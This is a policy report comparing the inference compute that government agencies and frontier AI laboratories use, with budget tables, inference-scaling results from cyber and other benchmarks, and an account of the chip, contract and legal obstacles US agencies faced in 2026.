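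One could test this view by giving the same team more and more compute for the same evaluation. If the team stops finding anything new at a level an agency can afford, the government needs a fixed amount and should buy that much. If every tenfold increase uncovers another dangerous ability, the amount it needs depends on what the laboratories and other likely users can spend.

### What the disagreement turns on

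These views can all be right about different agencies, or about the same agency at different times. An agency that defends federal networks might lack permission in June, chips in September and staff the following spring. Which view fits best overall depends on four questions.

1. **How large is the gap, and is it closing?** A tenfold gap that shrinks every year would favour waiting. A thousandfold gap that grows would favour acting early, at least for work that has to keep up with someone else.

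2. **What does extra compute buy?** OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that rule, each tenfold increase adds the same amount, so going from ten servers to a thousand improves an answer no more than going from one to a hundred. But a thousand servers can still check a hundred times as many separate programs as ten can.

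3. **What has actually stopped agencies?** If approved projects have failed for lack of chips, the case for capacity is strong. If agencies have mostly lost time to legal disputes, contracts and clearances, a reserve would have made little difference.

4. **Who would control the capacity?** More chips make a government more capable, which is not the same as making it safer. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that AI could weaken already weak checks on the military, intelligence agencies and police, and that legislatures often lack both access and capacity themselves. Lehane wanted the compute to be "available under government control" but didn't say which part of the government should control it.

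## How far government inference falls short of the laboratories'

Nobody has published a direct comparison of how much inference governments and AI laboratories use. But OpenAI has disclosed a good deal about its internal use, and some government budgets are public, so a rough estimate is possible. The gap varies greatly between agencies.

### What OpenAI's researchers use

The best figures are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November 18 report on how the company's research staff use AI agents. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, at the list prices outside customers pay. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is equivalent to nearly two agents running around the clock for each researcher.

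These figures are rising quickly. In mid-August the median was a little over $600 a day, so it roughly quadrupled in about two months. That fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The programmer Willison (2026) guessed from the chart for the months up to August that spending had jumped after staff got access to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. If so, a better model made people want more compute, and an agency's demand might jump too when it gets a frontier model.

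A researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. The same rate of use by a thousand officials would cost $600 million a year.

That sum is at list price, which includes a profit margin that OpenAI doesn't pay itself. If running the chips cost the company 40 cents for every dollar of list price (an invented figure), $600,000 of use would cost OpenAI $240,000, while an agency spending $240,000 at list price would get only 40% as much use. But when chips are scarce, every hour of chip time a researcher uses is an hour OpenAI can't sell, so list price is a fair measure of what the company gives up.

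The median also doesn't show how much the largest users use. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that top researchers used as much as $23,000 a day, which would be $5.75 million over a working year. If nine researchers out of ten use $2,400 a day and the tenth uses $23,000, the median is $2,400 but the average is $4,460. A government that budgeted the median amount for each researcher would have a little over half of what it needed to match the group.

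OpenAI's spending has had mixed results. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them without human intervention, up from 23% in March. Task lengths are measured by how long a person would take. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers changed what they delegated over those months, so part of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better.

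Udinmwen reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. An agency that plans its own data center would therefore still need people who can write and repair the software that serves a model to its users.

An agency that spent as much as OpenAI might still have a lower success rate. Mink, writing for The Rundown AI, argued that early access gives laboratories time to develop ways of working with a model, and that large inference budgets then let them apply those methods at scale. An agency that got the model on release day would start months behind even with the same budget.

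### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Daily averages leave out the largest single jobs. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If all of them ran the whole time, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years for one agent running continuously. An agency that could run 100 agents at a time would need about a year to do as much work.

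The figures for OpenAI's researchers allow a very rough estimate of the run's cost. In August, $600 bought about 25 hours of agent time, or $24 an hour. In October, $2,400 bought about 46 hours, or $53 an hour. At those rates, the run would have cost between $21 million and $46 million at list prices. This estimate mixes medians with averages and assumes that agents doing mathematics use tokens about as fast as agents writing code, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. It also leaves out any failed attempts before the successful run. If CAISI spent nothing on staff, the $84 million a year that IFP proposed as its minimum budget would pay for between two and four such runs.

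The hardware is a smaller obstacle than the price. In the earlier hypothetical example, a server with eight chips runs a hundred agents, so 10,000 agents would need 800 chips. Even if each agent had needed its own chip, the run would have used only about 0.6% of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A rich government could own 10,000 chips. Running many jobs of this size at once would be much harder for a government, but OpenAI could do it by taking chips from other work.

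The solution also came with a proof that a computer could check, which greatly reduced the work people had to do. Other results needed more human attention. OpenAI released a larger set of mathematical results on October 6, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, The Rundown AI reported.

### How laboratories divide their compute

Researchers' daily use of agents accounts for a small share of OpenAI's compute spending. The company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Assuming it has 2,000 research staff, their agent use at the median rate comes to $1.2 billion a year, or 2.4% of the total. Allowing for the heaviest users might double that, but valuing the use at cost instead of list price would bring it down again.

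Most of the rest goes to customers, experiments and training. In Epoch AI's earlier estimate, OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve customers. The share may have been smaller at Anthropic. According to a chart published by Voronoi, the company spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on compute for inference, a split of about 60 to 40. The brokerage Longport noted that these figures cover 2025, come from reports in The Information and are partly speculative.

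Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, gave firmer numbers in the prospectuses they had to publish before selling shares. MiniMax devoted 78% of its compute spending to research and development, and Z.ai about 95%, though the figures cover only part of 2025. Both had far fewer customers than Anthropic.

None of this isolates internal inference, the quantity that matters most here, because "research and development" covers several kinds of work. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development in 2024, of which only about 10% went into the final training runs for models it released. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, synthetic data and other work. Producing synthetic data is itself inference, since one model writes training material for another. Spending on internal inference is therefore somewhere between the researchers' agent bill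 and the whole research budget, which is a very wide range.

Better data may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to follow how laboratories allocate compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, make a more detailed proposal that each company log the chip-hours and type of work for every job, with separate categories for research, inference for customers and inference inside the company. Such logs would let a government see how much compute it would need to keep up with the laboratories.

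Matching a laboratory's research takes chips for experiments as well as for the agents that write the code and launch them. On these rough numbers, if half of OpenAI's $50 billion goes to research of all kinds, the $1.2 billion for agents is about a twentieth of the research spending. An agency that paid for the agents but not the experiments would have many automated researchers and no way to test their ideas. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the government to repeat automated AI research as a check on insiders. It matters much less for an agency that wants agents to search software for flaws, since that work is nearly all inference.

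### What governments spend

Governments' figures are less complete than the laboratories'. Most are budgets or contract ceilings, which show the most an agency could spend on inference, and actual spending may be far lower.

In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, or up to $800 million in total. Spread over the department's roughly three million people, that is about $270 each, less than the median OpenAI researcher used in an hour of an eight-hour day in October 2026. Most soldiers don't do research, so it is fairer to consider only specialists. If the Pentagon had spent all the money on tokens, it could have given about 1,300 of them OpenAI's median level of use for a year. But the contracts were for developing prototypes, and some of the money would have gone on engineers.

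CAISI is far smaller. For 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute that later became CAISI, enough for 17 people at OpenAI's median rate if the institute had no other costs. The $84 million proposed by IFP would cover 140 people, fewer than the 184 staff IFP had earlier proposed. CAISI probably gets much of its inference free through its testing agreements with companies, so its budget may understate how much inference it can run. Outsiders may also find it harder to judge that amount from CAISI's results. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

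The UK's AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million a year, close to what IFP wants for CAISI. It also has priority access to national computing facilities that the government values at over £1.5 billion. The largest of these operating in 2025 was Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips roughly comparable to the H100. OpenAI was using about 310 times as many H100-equivalents at the end of that year, and the institute has to share Isambard with British researchers. Closed models normally stay on the companies' own servers, so when the institute tests them, Isambard is useful mainly for work other than running the models.

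The NSA may differ from all of these. The Washington Sun reported that the agency was spending billions of dollars on testing AI models in 2026. DiMolfetta described it as having a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, so large spending is plausible. But that total could include buildings, chips that will last for years, contractors and staff. "Testing" at a spy agency could also cover some operational use.

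The table converts these amounts into people at $600,000 a year each, assuming unrealistically that every dollar goes on tokens at list price.

| Budget | Amount | People at OpenAI's median rate |
|---|---|---|
| US institute that became CAISI, 2024 | up to $10 million | 17 |
| IFP's proposed minimum for CAISI | $84 million a year | 140 |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | about 145 |
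| One Pentagon contract at its ceiling | $200 million | 333 |
| Each billion the NSA spends | $1 billion | 1,667 |

The NSA's reported spending would put it within reach of a laboratory's everyday agent use, if much of the money buys inference. OpenAI's whole compute budget of $50 billion is still up to 25 times as large, if the NSA's reported "billions" means at least two. It is about 600 times the budget IFP proposes for CAISI. Counting only the half of OpenAI's compute that doesn't serve customers would halve both ratios. The ratios compare a company's spending on compute with an agency's spending on everything, so the real gaps in compute are probably wider, except where a company gives an agency free tokens.

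A single figure for "the government" would hide these differences. A president who could use the NSA's capacity for any purpose would have much more compute than a small office in the Commerce Department, and a member of Congress would have almost none.

### What falling prices change

At the British tests' price, a thousand attempts at difficult cyber tasks would cost $12.5 million. If the cost kept falling at Roodman and Bye's rate of 13-fold a year, it would fall 169-fold in two years, and the same level of performance would cost about $74,000.

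The cost of an individual task can fall at a very different rate from the average. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate of 13-fold a year. An agency can't assume that its work will get cheaper at either rate, particularly if it involves long tasks that differ greatly from exam questions.

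Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion a year on inference and an agency spends $10 million. Each task costs $1,000 today, and the agency needs 50,000 tasks a year. In one scenario, both budgets stay the same for two years. In the other, the agency's budget doubles each year and the laboratory's quadruples, the rate that Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives for Anthropic's spending on compute.

| | Today | Two years on, same budgets | Two years on, growing budgets |
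|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one task | $1,000 | $5.92 | $5.92 |
| Laboratory's tasks | 1 million | 169 million | 2.7 billion |
| Agency's tasks | 10,000 | 1.69 million | 6.76 million |
| Agency's capacity as a share of its need | 20% | 34 times over | 135 times over |
| Laboratory's tasks for each agency task | 100 | 100 | 400 |

The agency's shortage ends once the price of inference falls fivefold. That takes about seven and a half months if the price falls 13-fold a year, or a year if it falls fivefold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's other estimate. Even then, the laboratory runs a hundred times as much inference as the agency, or four hundred times as much if the laboratory's budget grows faster than the agency's.

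In the table, prices fall equally for laboratories and agencies, which may not be true in practice. A laboratory can use a new, more efficient model internally before anyone else has it. An agency on a classified network has to wait for the model to arrive there and may have to run it on older chips. The wait and any older chips make the gap wider than the difference in budgets alone would.

Competition, by contrast, can narrow the gap, because some of any fall in list prices may come from companies accepting thinner profit margins. That helps an agency that pays list price but not the laboratory, which already pays only the cost. In the example with an invented cost of 40 cents per dollar, an agency would get two and a half times as much for its money if the margin vanished. That gain can happen only once, and it is small next to a hundredfold gap.

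### Whether there are chips to buy

Low token prices do little for an agency that can't get enough tokens. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seemed to be growing about tenfold. If supply and demand started equal and grew at those rates, supply would cover only 30% to 40% of demand after a year. The comparison is rough and was presented as informal analysis, but it led Epoch AI to think that a compute shortage was near or had already begun.

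An agency that needs the strongest model on approved hardware may face a shortage that a general index of token prices doesn't show. ITPro reported that one such index fell from over $2 per million tokens in June 2026 to 99 cents on September 5. A severe shortage would normally raise prices, but an average can fall when customers move to smaller, cheaper models while the best ones remain hard to get, and companies sometimes limit each customer's use instead of charging more.

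Falling prices haven't reduced OpenAI's internal use, either. The median researcher's daily bill rose fourfold between mid-August and October, so use grew even faster than spending. OpenAI wrote in its September report that compute is a "gating factor" for research and may become a more important one as other obstacles shrink. Spending can't keep doubling every month, since that would mean a 4,096-fold increase in a year, and at some point the company will have to ration agents or take chips from something else.

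Much more supply is coming. The large cloud companies were on course in June to invest $770 billion in 2026, according to the same Epoch AI newsletter. The secret chip request for US spy agencies described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) is a little over 1% of that. A government that wants more chips is therefore a small buyer, so its orders shouldn't move prices much, but suppliers also have larger customers to satisfy.

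The leading laboratories' computing power has been growing faster than the world's total. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year. A government whose compute also tripled that year would have seen it fall by about a quarter relative to OpenAI's. To keep pace, it would have had to quadruple its compute.

The laboratories could also slow down. Dean and Larsen's proposal is meant to make that possible by moving chips from research that makes models more capable to other uses. In their illustration, which isn't based on any company's real figures, this research falls from 66% to 20% of a laboratory's compute, and serving customers takes 51%. Governments would be among the customers, so the slowdown could both ease their shortage and reduce the insiders' lead.

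That depends on the chips leaving research, and OpenAI's experience in August suggests they wouldn't by default. After evidence emerged that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the company restricted where staff could run it. OpenAI reported that within a week, the number of chips devoted to Astra-class models in one kind of training had fallen by 59%, but researchers' use of chips for other models had risen enough to offset about 85% of the decline.

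## What extra inference compute buys

A laboratory with a hundred times an agency's compute sometimes gets nearly a hundred times as much out of it, and sometimes gets only a slightly better answer, or the same one. This depends mainly on whether anyone can easily check the answers and on how many separate pieces of work there are to do.

### Longer work and more attempts

A user can apply more compute to a task in two ways without changing the model. One agent can work for longer, which gives it time to plan, run tests and fix its own mistakes. Or many agents can attempt the task separately, and the user keeps the best result. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ord compared longer work to giving an employee 100 or 1,000 minutes for a client report instead of ten. Separate attempts are more like giving the same brief to a hundred employees who don't talk to each other.

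If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

At *p* = 5%, a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time, ten attempts produce at least one success 40% of the time, and a hundred do so 99.4% of the time. Easier and harder tasks look quite different:

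| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Extra attempts matter most on tasks near the limit of what the model can do. If an agency can run ten attempts at each task and a laboratory a hundred, both will almost certainly manage the easy task. On the middle task, the laboratory is nearly sure to succeed, while the agency is more likely to fail than succeed. On the hardest, both will probably fail, but the laboratory is almost ten times as likely to succeed.

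Real attempts aren't independent, because copies of a model share its training and its blind spots. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in half of a set and no chance of solving the rest, its average success rate is 5%, as in the middle row, but a hundred attempts at each problem will solve only half of the set. A run of failures is evidence that the model can't solve the problem.

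A single agent working for longer can also get stuck. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested models that could keep submitting answers until they ran out of tokens or gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. On four of the five main benchmarks, at least 92% of runs without feedback on correctness ended because the model repeated its answer.

The formula also counts a correct answer as a success when nobody identifies it. If a computer can test each answer, picking the right one out of a hundred takes almost no effort. Without a test, someone has to read all hundred or let the agents vote, and voting fails when enough of them give the same wrong answer.

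Even a good test can pass more wrong answers than right ones when correct answers are rare. If a test wrongly passes 1% of bad answers, a hundred attempts at the hardest task in the table would produce, on average, 0.1 correct answers and one wrong answer that passes. About ten out of eleven answers that pass would then be wrong.

### Tests of cyber skills at different budgets

For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested models from November 2025 and earlier on private sets of cyber tasks, allowing up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Around 8% of the tasks were solved with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. Newer models gained more from the large budgets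 than older ones. AISI warned that its samples were too small to give precise success rates.

These runs cost about $10 on average at the 50-million-token limit, and the most expensive cost less than $60. A thousand average runs would cost about $10,000, compared with $12.5 million for a thousand attempts at the price Breunig gave for Mythos. An agency's testing bill depends heavily on which model it has to test and on which tasks.

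AISI's later *More compute, more capability* measured the gain by task length, in hours a skilled person would need. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks of about two hours. With 50 million, twenty times as many, that length rose sevenfold to about 14 hours. AISI estimated that one test would take a human expert 20 hours, and no model could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An agency that capped its attempts at 10 million would have recorded no completions, even from a model that could finish the test with more.

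But a newer model can improve results much more than extra compute can. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two long cyber tests. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised scores by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. At 10 million tokens, the average score on a 32-step test rose from 1.7 steps for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the newest. An agency limited to GPT-4o couldn't have closed that gap with ten times the compute. This is good evidence for the view that governments should worry about access first.

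### Other tasks and other setups

Results outside cyber vary much more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports the average gain for six models, with these results among them:

| Benchmark | Increase in tokens per attempt | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
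| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

The mathematics result comes from only twelve problems. The software result is small partly because 16 million tokens is already a large budget. AISI measured a gain of about 25% on software benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The medical result is harder to discount, because a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference.

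Feedback seems to explain much of this. On Humanity's Last Exam, retrying added 25 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 points when they didn't. AISI likewise concluded that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

How the user sets up the model can matter more than the budget, so an agency with good engineers might get more from it than one with twice the money. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored 38.6% and the whole test cost $48,090. At maximum effort it scored 62.7% and the test cost only $26,098, because thinking longer before each move let it finish in fewer moves. When ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, switched to a setup that preserved the model's reasoning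 between moves, Astra scored above 98% at every effort level from medium up, for less than $20,000 each time.

More thinking doesn't keep paying off forever, either. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* notes that a model's scores typically level off as its thinking time increases.

### What large teams of agents add

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 100 agents 12 hours on each of 12 tasks that a computer could score, from formal mathematics to structural design. All the agents ran the same small model, Qwen3.8-27B. When the agents worked separately, 20 achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved.

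A simple model explains why. If scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best of *N* independent attempts will on average score about

*μ* + *σ*√(2 ln *N*)

for large *N*. Using exact values, the best of ten attempts is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a hundred about 2.5, and the best of a thousand about 3.2. It takes ten times as many attempts to gain one more standard deviation, and then another ten times to gain 0.7.

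Wang and colleagues found that the best way to use 100 agents was usually to split them into ten separate teams of ten and keep the best team's result. On average, this beat 100 agents working separately by 27%. Agents in a team shared notes on a forum, which raised their scores at first, but a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64 on all four tasks where the researchers tried both. Adding a manager to assign the work made teams worse.

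These results suggest that an agency can make up for part of a compute gap, and may even make up for a weaker model, by organising its agents well. For the price of five runs of GPT-5.6-sol, a frontier model, teams of the small model scored higher on four of eight tasks. This approach depends on a computer being able to score each result.

Running one agent for longer also has limits. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) gave four commercial coding agents up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems. At first, several agents improved faster than they would have by restarting repeatedly and keeping the best attempt, but by the largest budgets all four were improving more slowly than that. On one packing puzzle, three medium-length sessions gave better results than one long session or ten short ones with the same total tokens. In a programming contest with historical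 human entries, the top ten people kept improving for days and overtook the agents.

For planning a budget, *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, offers a formula that combines the number of agents *N* with their running time *t*. Performance out of 100 is

*P* = 100*g* / (*g* + 1), where *g* = *α* log(*γt* + 1) log(*βN* + 1)

and *α*, *β* and *γ* are constants fitted to the system. Because the two logarithms multiply, extra agents do little unless each has time to get something done. The formula assumes diminishing returns from the start, so it isn't separate evidence for them.

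### What a tenth of the compute gets

Many of these results roughly follow the logarithmic rule that OpenAI described to the White House in 2025. Ord warned in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that the companies' charts make this look better than it is. Each step along the bottom of such a chart stands for a tenfold increase in compute, so a straight line means that steady progress requires exponentially more compute. He called this the signature of brute force, though he guessed that OpenAI's early reasoning models did better than repeated attempts would. On most benchmarks the line is straight only for scores between about 20% and 80%, and it flattens as scores approach 100%.

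Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) derived the same pattern mathematically in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*. A rough intuition is that tasks differ hugely in how much compute they need. If equal numbers of tasks need 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens, each tenfold increase in the token budget makes the same number of additional tasks feasible.

In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If each doubling of tokens added the same number of percentage points, the model would succeed about 12% of the time with 5 million. A laboratory that split 50 billion tokens evenly over 1,000 problems of this kind would then solve about 300, and an agency with a tenth as many tokens would solve about 120.

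| | Problems tried | Tokens per problem | Success rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 1,000 | 50 million | 30% | 300 |
| Agency, spreading its tokens | 1,000 | 5 million | 12% | 120 |
| Agency, concentrating them | 100 | 50 million | 30% | 30 |

With 10% of the laboratory's compute, the agency solves 40% as many problems by spreading its tokens, though it will mostly miss the hard ones. Logarithmic returns help the smaller user only when the larger one runs out of new problems to work on, as the laboratory does here with just 1,000. If there were 10,000, the laboratory could also spread its tokens and solve about 1,200, ten times as many as the agency.

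Having less compute is a greater disadvantage in direct contests. Liu and colleagues proved that if two users make independent attempts at the same task, and one makes ten times as many, that user will have the best result 10 times out of 11. This is because every attempt is equally likely to be the best, and that user made ten of every eleven. With a hundred times as many attempts, the larger user wins 100 times out of 101. This holds for any continuous distribution of scores, but it doesn't measure how much better the winning result is. The difference could decide a contest or be too small to notice.

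### Work that compute doesn't speed up

Some parts of a project take the same time no matter how many agents work on them. Adding agents to an experiment with living cells, for example, doesn't make the cells grow faster.

If *A* is the time a project spends on work that agents can share, *B* is the time it spends on everything else, and *k* is the increase in compute, then

total time = *A* / *k* + *B*

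If a project needs four weeks of analysis and six weeks of laboratory work, using ten times the compute for the analysis cuts the total from ten weeks to 6.4. Another tenfold increase saves only two and a half more days.

Better analysis can shorten the rest of a project too, for example by ruling out experiments that would have failed. But agents can also produce ideas faster than anyone can test them. Much government work is similarly limited by steps that more inference can't speed up, such as waiting for a satellite to pass over a site or persuading a foreign official to talk.

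### Which government work gains most

Finding software flaws probably gains the most from extra inference compute, because a computer can confirm many of the flaws and agencies depend on so many programs that there is usually another one to check. The next limit is repair. If agents find 1,000 flaws a week and staff can write and install fixes for only 100, more searching just makes the list of unfixed flaws longer. Agents can write many of the fixes, but someone still has to make sure that a fix doesn't break a system people rely on.

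The compute needed to sift intelligence grows in proportion to the amount of material, so an agency that can read 10% of its intercepted messages needs ten times the compute to read them all. But if only 1,000 of 10 million messages matter, and a model wrongly flags 1% of the rest, analysts get about 100,000 false alarms. Reading the flagged messages a second time takes only about 1% more compute. This cuts the false alarms to about 1,000 if the second reading's mistakes are independent of the first's, but removes none if the same model repeats its mistakes. A different model might therefore help more than extra chips for the first one.

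When testing models, an agency should give each attempt as many tokens as a well-resourced user would, even if that means running fewer tasks. If the true success rate is 30%, a test of 100 randomly chosen tasks typically misses it by about 5 percentage points, and a test of 1,000 by about 1.5. That loss of precision is modest given that the smaller test uses about a tenth of the compute. Cutting the tokens per task instead would lower the score every time, and nobody could tell from the result by how much. Running fewer tasks is riskier when the agency is looking for one rare, dangerous behaviour, because a small sample may never contain it. AISI is working on how to find the smallest budget that gives a reliable answer, and how to predict the results of high-compute runs from runs that use less.

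Strategic advice gains the least from extra compute. A president's question about how a rival will react to sanctions is a single task, so even a small office has enough compute to run the best model on it at length. Nobody can test the answer in advance, and it may take years to learn whether it was right. The medical benchmark is probably the closest comparison, though not a very close one. Longer runs barely helped there, but splitting the same compute among ten separate attempts raised the chance of at least one good answer from 50% to 78%. This helps only if someone can recognise the good answer, which for strategic advice takes an experienced adviser.

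Current models also struggle with ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. For advice, a government would do better to get the newest model early and have good people question its answers than to buy thousands more chips.

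## What held up US agencies in 2026

Chips, contracts, a court case and a lack of instructions were among the things that delayed US agencies' use of frontier models in 2026. Chips were the binding constraint only where having twice as many suitable chips would have let an agency get more work out of a model.

Most of the episodes involve Mythos, a line of Anthropic models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic announced the first, Mythos Preview, in early April and considered it too dangerous for general release. About 50 organisations got access through an early-access programme called Project Glasswing.

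The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic for the right to put the company's models to "any lawful use", because Anthropic refused to allow autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February the Pentagon moved to cut Anthropic off as a "supply chain risk", a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 19 that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview anyway. Three days earlier, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) had described talks between Anthropic and the White House about wider federal use of the model.

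### The April objection

Later that month Anthropic proposed to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120 organisations. The White House objected for two reasons, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. It was concerned about misuse. A small group from a private online forum had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. It was also concerned that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without degrading the government's own use.

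If 50 users share a fixed amount of compute equally and 70 more arrive, each user's share falls by 58%. Anthropic could have avoided this by serving the government first or by taking chips from other customers, but nothing public suggests that it had promised officials to do either.

David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less compute than its competitors, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom for more compute, but it would take time to arrive. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 also put Anthropic behind OpenAI, with 1.2 million H100-equivalents compared with 1.7 million.

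Still, if each of the 120 organisations ran 1,000 agents day and night, together they would need 9,600 chips at the earlier hypothetical rate of eight chips per hundred agents. That is less than 1% of Anthropic's 1.2 million. Mythos may well need several times as many chips per agent, but even then Anthropic could have supplied them if it was willing to leave someone else with fewer.

"Compute is not a constraint," an Anthropic spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. That is hard to believe of the company as a whole. The New York Times reported in May that Anthropic's chatbot had suffered outages and that the company sometimes metered use at peak hours. The Next Web also linked Anthropic's fundraising to the need for infrastructure to run Mythos at scale. But Anthropic could have been short of chips overall and still had plenty for its most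 important customers, so the statement may have been true of Mythos.

Later events count somewhat against the officials' concern. DiMolfetta reported that by late June Anthropic had expanded Glasswing to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, more than the number the White House had opposed. Nobody said publicly that the NSA's service got worse as a result. In April, officials only feared a shortage of compute, while the 70 companies were actually waiting for the White House's approval.

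### The chips that spy agencies lacked

The evidence for a real shortage comes from the May report in the New York Times, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also carried. Current and former officials said a lack of chips had made it harder for the CIA, the NSA and other agencies to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks. Those versions required Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, which combines AI processors with a general-purpose one.

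An agency can't simply swap its old chips for Grace Blackwells, which need an enormous amount of electricity and a specialised liquid cooling system. Suppose a classified data center is cooled by fans and has 1.5 megawatts of power, enough for 100 racks at 15 kilowatts each. If one rack of new chips needs 120 kilowatts, the same supply can feed only 12 racks, and fans can't remove that much heat from a rack. (These numbers are invented but realistic.) The operator has to bring in more power and install coolant pipes, or put up another building, before it can make much use of the new racks.

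Commercial data centers need the same upgrades, and their owners have been making them for years. The agencies can't use those sites for classified work, because classified data centers are physically separate and follow stricter security rules. In 2025, Amazon Web Services, which hosts most of the agencies' classified models, announced a $50 billion upgrade of its government cloud. But cloud companies can't quickly convert a commercial site into a classified one. Classified networks are also isolated, so they can't use spare chips elsewhere when demand rises.

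The agencies hadn't set aside enough money to build facilities for the current chips. Federal budgeting starts early, so the money they were spending in May 2026 came from plans they had begun around the spring of 2024, before laboratories started to get large gains from using more compute on each task.

The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy chips, partly to make more room for Grace Blackwells, but Congress still had to agree to it. The administration was also moving $800 million from other purposes to acquire some capacity sooner. Even if all the money had arrived at once, the agencies would have faced a significant delay while Amazon and other companies built the data centers.

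Part of the agencies' trouble was in testing the newest ChatGPT at all, which takes only a modest number of chips as long as they are the right kind and in the right building. A government trying to keep up with a laboratory would face a different shortage. If each chip costs $60,000, including its share of the building, power and cooling (another invented figure), $800 million pays for about 13,000 chips, enough for roughly 160,000 agents in the earlier example. So in the short run, the agencies probably lacked suitable buildings more than money.

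It isn't clear in what sense the newest ChatGPT "required" the new chips. The model may have been too large to fit on older chips, or the slower links between them may have made it too slow to be useful. Or OpenAI may have prepared its software only for the new chips. In that case, engineers could have relieved part of the shortage by adapting the software to older chips, without any new hardware.

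### Getting round the shortage

Mythos ran more efficiently on the new chips but could also run on the previous generation. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, worked around the chip shortage by authorising the NSA to keep using an advanced Anthropic model despite the Pentagon's label. An agency's capacity depends on which models its machines can run, so access to a second model can help as much as new hardware.

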